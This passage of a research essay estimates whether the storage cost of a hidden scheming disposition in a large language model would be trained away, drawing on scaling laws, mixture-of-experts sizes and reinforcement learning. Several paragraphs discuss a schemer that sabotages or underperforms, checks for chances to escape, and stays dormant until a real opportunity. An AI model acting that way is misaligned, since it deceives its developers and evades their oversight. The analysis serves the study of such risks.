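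Noise can even delete something useful. If all the weights into and out of a neuron reach zero, gradient descent can never revive it. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, show that, in one dimension, noise draws the weights towards such a point when

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

L″ is the curvature of the loss at zero, and D is the strength of the noise, which grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size. When moving away from zero would lower the loss, L″ is negative, but enough noise still satisfies the condition. This could keep a weak, newly forming disposition from growing, but the same would apply to weak useful features.

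Weight decay could also favour one motive over another. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proves that when several circuits give identical outputs on the training data, weight decay favours those that need smaller weights. If a circuit's output grows faster than the square of its weights, the circuit that needs the smallest weights takes over completely, while if it grows more slowly, every circuit keeps a share. If an honest motive and a scheming one produced the same behaviour in training, whichever needed smaller weights could displace the other in this way.

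The part of a disposition that recognises a real opportunity might escape most of these pressures. If nothing in training activates it, its weights receive no gradient and so no gradient noise. Beneventano and colleagues found that weights attached to inputs that are always zero in the training data disappear only with weight decay. In a language model, overlap with other features would probably still expose the dormant weights to some gradient noise.

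### Changing the assumptions

The adapter-sized disposition is the most useful case for testing the estimate, since the smallest disposition is far below any plausible threshold. Each row below is for a model with 1 trillion parameters and changes only one assumption.

| Changed assumption | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| None | 6 × 10^−7 |
| The exponent that makes the cost highest | 1 × 10^−6 |
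| Coupled scaling law, 200 tokens per parameter | 1 × 10^−6 |
| Storage at 0.2 bits per parameter | 6 × 10^−6 |
| Weights already in use, at 30 times the cost | 2 × 10^−5 |
| Displaced facts that each appear 100 times | 3 × 10^−4 |
| Ten intermediate results that vary at every token | 3 × 10^−3 |

The exponent has little effect on the estimated loss cost. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found values from 0.19 to 0.31 for public model families, lower than the 0.35 used here, although larger models in some families also saw more text. A lower exponent leaves more loss for extra parameters to remove, but each parameter removes a smaller share of it. If the size-related loss at 1 billion parameters stays fixed, the loss cost at 1 trillion is highest with an exponent of about 0.145, where it is only 1.7 times the original estimate.

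The row for the coupled law uses the constants in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*. Videau and colleagues tested their own fit of the coupled law on runs of up to 25 billion parameters, only a fortieth of the size in question.

For inefficient storage alone to raise the loss cost to 0.001 nats, the network would have to store the disposition at about 0.001 bits per parameter, hundreds of times below any capacity measured in the experiments described earlier. The factor of 30 for weights already in use comes from deleting layers of a trained Llama-2 model, and further training would repair part of that damage. Combining this factor with storage at 0.2 bits per parameter and the coupled law gives a loss cost of about 0.0004 nats.

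Counting lost facts directly again gives a much higher estimate than the scaling law, but only if the model's capacity is filled with facts that each appear at least 100 times in 20 trillion tokens. For the separate policy, the same method gives a loss increase of 0.07 nats. That is about twice the total loss that the Chinchilla law attributes to limited model size, so the method cannot hold when a large amount of capacity is displaced.

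Barring a combination of unlikely assumptions, a scheming disposition would raise the loss by more than 0.001 nats only if it were constantly active. If about 100 other features were active at a time, three or four intermediate results that changed at every token would be enough. With 1,000 active features, it would take more than 30. Interference from this activity also produces a gradient against it, because reducing the activity immediately lowers the loss. Training would therefore probably push the disposition toward inactivity during ordinary work without removing it.

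### Reward instead of loss

If a disposition forms during reinforcement learning, the capacity it takes up would lower reward rather than raise loss, and the scaling laws used here do not estimate how much a parameter adds to reward.

Long tasks could magnify the effect of a small increase in loss. If loss rises by δ per token, the probability of producing a particular text of n tokens is multiplied, on average, by e^(−nδ). For the adapter-sized disposition, that probability falls by about 0.6% over 10,000 tokens and 43% over a million. These figures apply to producing one exact text. The success rate on most tasks should fall far less, because most tasks have many acceptable solutions and seldom depend on the rare facts that a model would lose first.

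Rewards are also noisy. On tasks that a model solves half the time, detecting a drop of one success per 100,000 attempts would take about 20 billion attempts with each model. Results vary between training runs too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the supervised fine-tuning of one model with different seeds and found that accuracy varied about twice as much as expected from the usual error bars for a finite test. This is only an indirect guide to how reward varies in reinforcement learning, because it measures accuracy after supervised training.

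Reinforcement learning is more likely to penalize a schemer for what it does than for the capacity its scheming takes up. Carlsmith points out that a model that sabotages its work or deliberately underperforms during training gives up reward by definition. One that puts too much effort into checking for a chance to escape also risks doing worse at its task. If a developer limits answers to 10,000 tokens, 100 tokens of such checking would use up 1% of the limit. Carlsmith still thinks other factors, such as how much written reasoning the model is allowed or when training stops, could easily swamp the small differences he estimates. A patient schemer could also avoid losing reward through sabotage by working normally until a real opportunity came. Its only handicap would then be the effort of occasional checks.

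## Whether future frontier models will have capacity to spare

The cost estimates so far are for a dense model with 1 trillion parameters trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The largest current models are mixtures of experts, and developers keep changing the models' size and the amount of training text. Some of these changes use more of a model's capacity, and others leave more of it unused.

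### Parameter and token counts in 2026

Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish either count, but several developers of open models publish both. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, gives figures for two generations of models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026) include smaller models.

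| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 16 | 480 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 21 | 670 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 43 | 1,300 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 82 | 2,800 |
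| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 110 | 2,500 |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | 32 billion | 3.8 billion | 10.5 trillion | 330 | 2,700 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 8.6 billion | 8.6 billion | 10.5 trillion | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Trinity Nano | 6 billion | 1 billion | 10 trillion | 1,700 | 10,000 |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 1.1 billion | 1.1 billion | 5 trillion | 4,700 | 4,700 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion parameters per token when generating text and 8 billion when processing a prompt. Its total parameter count excludes a separate lookup memory of 196 billion parameters.

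Moonshot's newest model is larger than any of these. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. The launch announcement by Kimi (2026) gives no token count, but K3 would have needed 56 trillion tokens to reach 20 per parameter. For closed models, we have only the rough size estimates discussed earlier. If the rumour that GPT-6 has 10 trillion parameters is right, it would need 200 trillion tokens to reach the same ratio.

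In the forgetting experiments, networks trained on about 100 tokens per parameter had room for new material, and the one that clearly ran out of room had been trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter. The large models in the table are at the low end of that range, where networks had room, if we count total parameters. If we count only active parameters, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash looks more heavily overtrained than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter.

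### Total or active parameters

Total parameters measure storage capacity better than active parameters do. In the tests with invented biographies, a mixture of experts stored nearly as much per total parameter as a dense network. Total size also predicted recall of obscure facts better than active size did.

Measures that depend on computation as well as storage give a result between the total and active parameter counts. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained a mixture with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, on the same trillion tokens. The mixture finished with slightly lower loss, so each of its parameters was worth at least a third of a dense one. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tested classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. On Qwen3.5 35B-A3B the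 error was 0.044, while the trend for dense models in the same family gives 0.028 at 35 billion parameters and 0.089 at 3 billion. If error follows a power law between those sizes, the mixture is equivalent on this measure to a dense model with about 13 billion parameters. The same calculation gives about 15 billion for Gemma-4 26B-A4B.

Even if a parameter in a mixture-of-experts model counts for only a third of a dense one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were trained on far fewer tokens per dense-equivalent parameter than the small dense models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 60 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on about 250.

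Sparse models may also leave more of their capacity unused because each expert learns from only a small part of the text. K3 sends each token to 16 of 896 experts, so the average expert trains on under 2% of the tokens. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes the updates to each expert noisier, which would explain why sparser models need larger batches and lower learning rates. In the biography tests, the mixture-of-experts model's storage disadvantage was likewise larger when each fact appeared 100 times than when it appeared 1,000 times.

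However, adding experts does not reduce interference between features. The K3 card lists a hidden dimension of 7,168, presumably the width of the residual stream. That is narrower than the 10,000 dimensions assumed earlier for a trillion-parameter model. A constantly active disposition would therefore interfere with other features slightly more in K3 than in those estimates, even though K3 has far more room to store it.

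### Why developers keep adding experts

Inactive experts add almost no computation, so a developer can increase total parameters without exceeding a fixed computing budget. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, studied how far this should go. They trained models with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters, and fitted

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + j/((1 − S)^δ × N^γ × G^η) + e

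N is the total number of parameters, D the number of tokens, S the share of parameters inactive for any one token, and G a measure of how finely the experts are divided. The other letters are fitted constants. The first term falls as total parameters grow, while the two terms containing 1 − S raise the predicted loss when only a small part of the model is used at a time.

At a fixed amount of computation, the benefit of more parameters outweighed the penalties at every sparsity level tested, up to 98.5% of parameters inactive. As sparsity rose, the best model had more total parameters, fewer active ones and a lower loss.

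In practice, hardware limits how sparse a model can usefully be. Sparse models have to move data between experts on different processors, and on 512 processors the sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per unit of computation as the densest. Sarkar and colleagues found that, with four machines running for five days, a less sparse design would reach a loss 0.031 nats lower than the sparsest one.

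Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) seem to disagree in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*. From 446 training runs, they conclude that the best share of active parameters falls from 43% for a model with 20 billion parameters to 20% at 1 trillion. But this comparison holds total parameters fixed and doesn't count the extra computation needed to activate more of them. When they account for that computation, the best share drops to between 5% and 9%. Leading open models activate an even smaller share, about 3% to 4%.

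The ratio of total to active parameters rose quickly and then levelled off. Tramel's *synthetic pretraining tracker* lists two large open models from March 2024, DBRX and Grok-1, which had about four total parameters for each active one. Kimi K2 had 31, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 33, and Kimi K3 has 27. The hardware costs that Sarkar and colleagues describe may explain why the ratio stopped rising. Total size has still grown, because K3 has about three times as many active parameters as K2.

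Sparse models also do best with more training text than dense ones. The formulas in *Towards Greater Leverage* imply that, with 10^24 operations, the best mixture-of-experts model would train on about twice as many tokens as the best dense model and do half as much computation per token. The additional text would take up some of the extra capacity, but total parameters would probably still grow by a larger factor than the text. The formulas come from training runs several thousand times smaller.

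The law fitted by Sarkar and colleagues can also be used to estimate how much the extra parameters reduce loss. Suppose the experts are divided as finely as any in the study, and 1% of a model's total parameters are removed without changing the active ones. The predicted loss rises by about 0.0004 nats for a model with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, and by about 0.0001 nats for one the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The refitted Chinchilla law gives almost the same two figures for dense models with those totals. The close match is partly luck, because the data determine most of the constants only in combination, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 20 times larger than the largest model used to fit the law. Still, it suggests that the earlier estimates for dense models are a reasonable guide to mixtures of experts, provided one uses the total parameter count.

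### Limited text and repetition

Developers can add parameters as fast as they can pay for memory, but good text is harder to find. *Kimi K2* describes high-quality human text as increasingly limited, and uses synthetic data to get more out of it. DCLM, a large web collection, starts with 280 trillion tokens, and its standard filter keeps 2.4%, or about 6.7 trillion. A model with 10 trillion parameters would need 30 passes over the filtered text to reach 20 tokens per parameter.

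Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, tested the effect of such repetition by holding the total number of training tokens fixed and reducing the number of unique ones. About eight passes over the same data did little harm to dense networks with 80 million parameters, but mixtures with the same number of active parameters began to degrade at four. By 32 passes, the mixtures had become worse than the dense networks.

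The harm from repetition depended on total parameters. Repetition harmed a dense network with 200 million parameters about as much as it harmed mixture-of-experts models with 158 million and 244 million total parameters, each with only 80 million active. This is further evidence that inactive experts store information.

The networks were memorising their training text. At 512 passes, the training loss of the 80-million-parameter dense network fell below 0.01. The storage measurements of 3.6 bits per parameter suggest that this network can hold roughly 290 million bits, or 58 million tokens at 5 bits each. Its training run was 1.6 billion tokens, so it could memorise all its text after about 28 passes. A mixture with 244 million parameters could hold three times as much text, so it could do this after about nine passes. These estimates fit the order in which the two kinds of network began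 to do worse. The corresponding figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 15 to 28 passes.

A shortage of text can therefore make a model's capacity either scarcer or more plentiful. Repeating the text a few times, or adding synthetic passages that restate the same facts, lets the network learn facts it would otherwise miss, which uses more of its capacity. With many repeats, the network can memorise the entire training set. Its training loss then approaches zero, and a hidden disposition would displace almost nothing that training rewards.

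Developers have good reason to avoid that second state, because it makes models worse on new text. Jha and colleagues found that strong dropout let mixture-of-experts models beat dense models even at 64 passes over the data. Dropout discourages memorisation, so it probably leaves some capacity unused or fills it with redundant copies.

### Facts kept outside the main weights

Adding a search tool to a finished model doesn't free any capacity, because pretraining has already rewarded the model for storing facts in its weights. Retrieval frees capacity only if the relevant passages are available during training, so that the model can read an answer instead of recalling it. Training on text without names, as in an experiment described earlier, also removes much of the reward for storing facts about particular people and places.

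DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a lookup memory called Engram, a set of large tables from which the model reads a few entries for each token. The entries are trained parameters, so their contents are still part of the model, but looking them up takes very little computation. If each of the tables' 196 billion parameters can store 2 bits, as ordinary weights can, the tables add room for about 390 billion bits. Nobody has published a measurement of how much such tables hold. To the extent that they store rote facts the ordinary weights would otherwise hold, they leave those weights more room for everything else, including a scheming disposition.

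### Overtraining and distillation

Small models are pushed hardest towards a shortage of capacity, because developers overtrain them to get models that are cheap to run. The 0.9-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model was trained on about 4,700 tokens per parameter in pretraining alone, or 5,700 if its embedding tables are excluded. That is two to three times the ratio for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and about a third of the ratio at which a network clearly ran out of capacity.

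Sparsity is a second way to make a model cheaper to run. The two LLM-jp-4 models were trained on the same number of tokens, but the mixture-of-experts model uses less than half as many parameters per token as the dense model and has almost four times as many in total. A company with large servers can therefore cut a model's running costs without using up its capacity to store what it learns. Phones and laptops have little memory, so a small dense model may be the only one that fits.

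Distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a larger or more specialised one, probably uses up a small model's capacity faster than training on ordinary text. Ordinary text shows only which token came next, while a teacher model can supply a probability for every token in the vocabulary. K2-Horizon's developers finished training their smallest model by having it write text and learn from several teachers' predictions on that text. DeepSeek used the same method to merge specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields into one model. Merging gives the model more to store without adding parameters, although much of what the specialists learned presumably overlaps.

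### Lower precision and more kinds of content

DeepSeek-V4 stores most of its experts' weights in 4 bits, and K3 trains with 4-bit weights from supervised fine-tuning onwards. In the biography tests, rounding weights to 4 bits cut capacity from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. At that rate K3 would hold about 2 trillion bits instead of 5.6 trillion. The lower figure is probably too low, because the tests rounded the weights only after training, whereas K3's training could adjust its weights to the lower precision.

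Lower precision also lets more parameters fit in the same memory. Four 4-bit weights take up as much memory as one 16-bit weight, and even at 0.7 bits each they would store 2.8 bits, compared with 2 for the 16-bit weight. Low precision therefore adds capacity if developers use the freed memory for a larger model.

New kinds of content use up some of this room. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on images as well as text, and K3 also has built-in vision. No one has measured how much capacity images take. In the multilingual experiments, a network needed only 1.4 times as many parameters for four times as many languages, which suggests that related content shares most of its storage. At that rate, the 2.8-fold increase from K2 to K3 would make room for about 70 times as many languages. Images may well share less storage with text than languages share with each other.

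### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning takes up a growing part of training, but it adds little that needs storing. A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit, so a billion attempts would supply at most a billion bits, which would fill 500 million parameters at 2 bits each. That is 0.02% of K3's parameters, but almost half of those in the smallest K2-Horizon model. Any written feedback or worked solutions used in post-training would add more.

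### The largest models and the small ones

The factors that leave capacity to spare look stronger for the largest models. DeepSeek reports that the pretrained DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is comparable to the pretrained DeepSeek-V4-Pro in world knowledge, reasoning and coding, with a third of the total parameters. If a model that much smaller can hold similar knowledge, the older model probably had spare capacity. The newer model's lookup memory and its training on more and better data could also explain the result, but even counting that memory, it has less than half as many parameters.

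The tests of world knowledge may also have missed rare facts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores lower than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to the model's smaller size, but gets comparable results on reasoning when given more time to think. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still trails much larger models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge. Extra parameters therefore still seem to add some knowledge to a large model, even if many of them are idle.

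The earlier estimate gives a rough idea of which models rare facts could fill. It assumes that each fact contains 10 bits and must be mentioned 100 times, and that a model stores 1 bit per parameter. To fill DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the training text would have to mention a suitable fact every two tokens, which is implausible. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would need a mention every eight tokens. The smallest K2-Horizon model would need one only every 470 tokens, which ordinary text could easily supply.

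A model's size also determines how much a disposition would raise the loss if the weights were full. By the refitted Chinchilla law, an adapter-sized disposition of 50 million parameters would add about 0.006 nats at 1 billion total parameters, 0.0004 at 8 billion and 0.0000001 at 2.8 trillion. The added loss becomes about 22 times smaller with each tenfold increase in total parameters. A future model with 10 trillion parameters could therefore be much fuller than today's models, and removing the disposition could still lower its loss by less than it would lower theirs.

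Small models are much more likely to be short of capacity, so the capacity argument is most likely to hold for them. They are also the least worrying candidates for scheming, which requires a model to understand its training and plan far ahead. But small models keep getting better at reasoning, even though their recall of facts hardly improves. A future model with 8 billion parameters might be able to scheme and also have little spare capacity. Removing the disposition would then lower the loss more noticeably, unless the disposition consisted of only a few links between existing concepts.

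### Signs that the balance is shifting

The number of tokens per total parameter is the easiest figure to track. To reach 1,000 tokens per parameter, a model the size of K3 would need 2,800 trillion tokens, ten times the unfiltered DCLM collection. Training on more text alone is therefore unlikely to make the largest models as densely packed as small ones. That could change if developers made their best models smaller, for instance because memory became expensive. Faster connections between processors would have the opposite effect, since they would make sparser models practical.

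A developer could directly measure how much extra capacity lowers the loss by adding experts while keeping the active parameters and the training text the same. If the loss of a model of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's size fell by much more than 0.0001 nats for each 1% increase in total parameters, capacity would be scarcer than the scaling laws suggest.

Comparing model generations, especially on obscure facts, would also help show whether capacity is scarce. If a smaller successor trained on the same sources matched an older model's reasoning but lost many of its rare facts, the older model was probably using its extra capacity. Developers could also repeat the test in which a network learns new material under a penalty for changing its old predictions. If a large model could no longer learn a new language without getting worse at its old ones, that would be strong evidence of scarcity.
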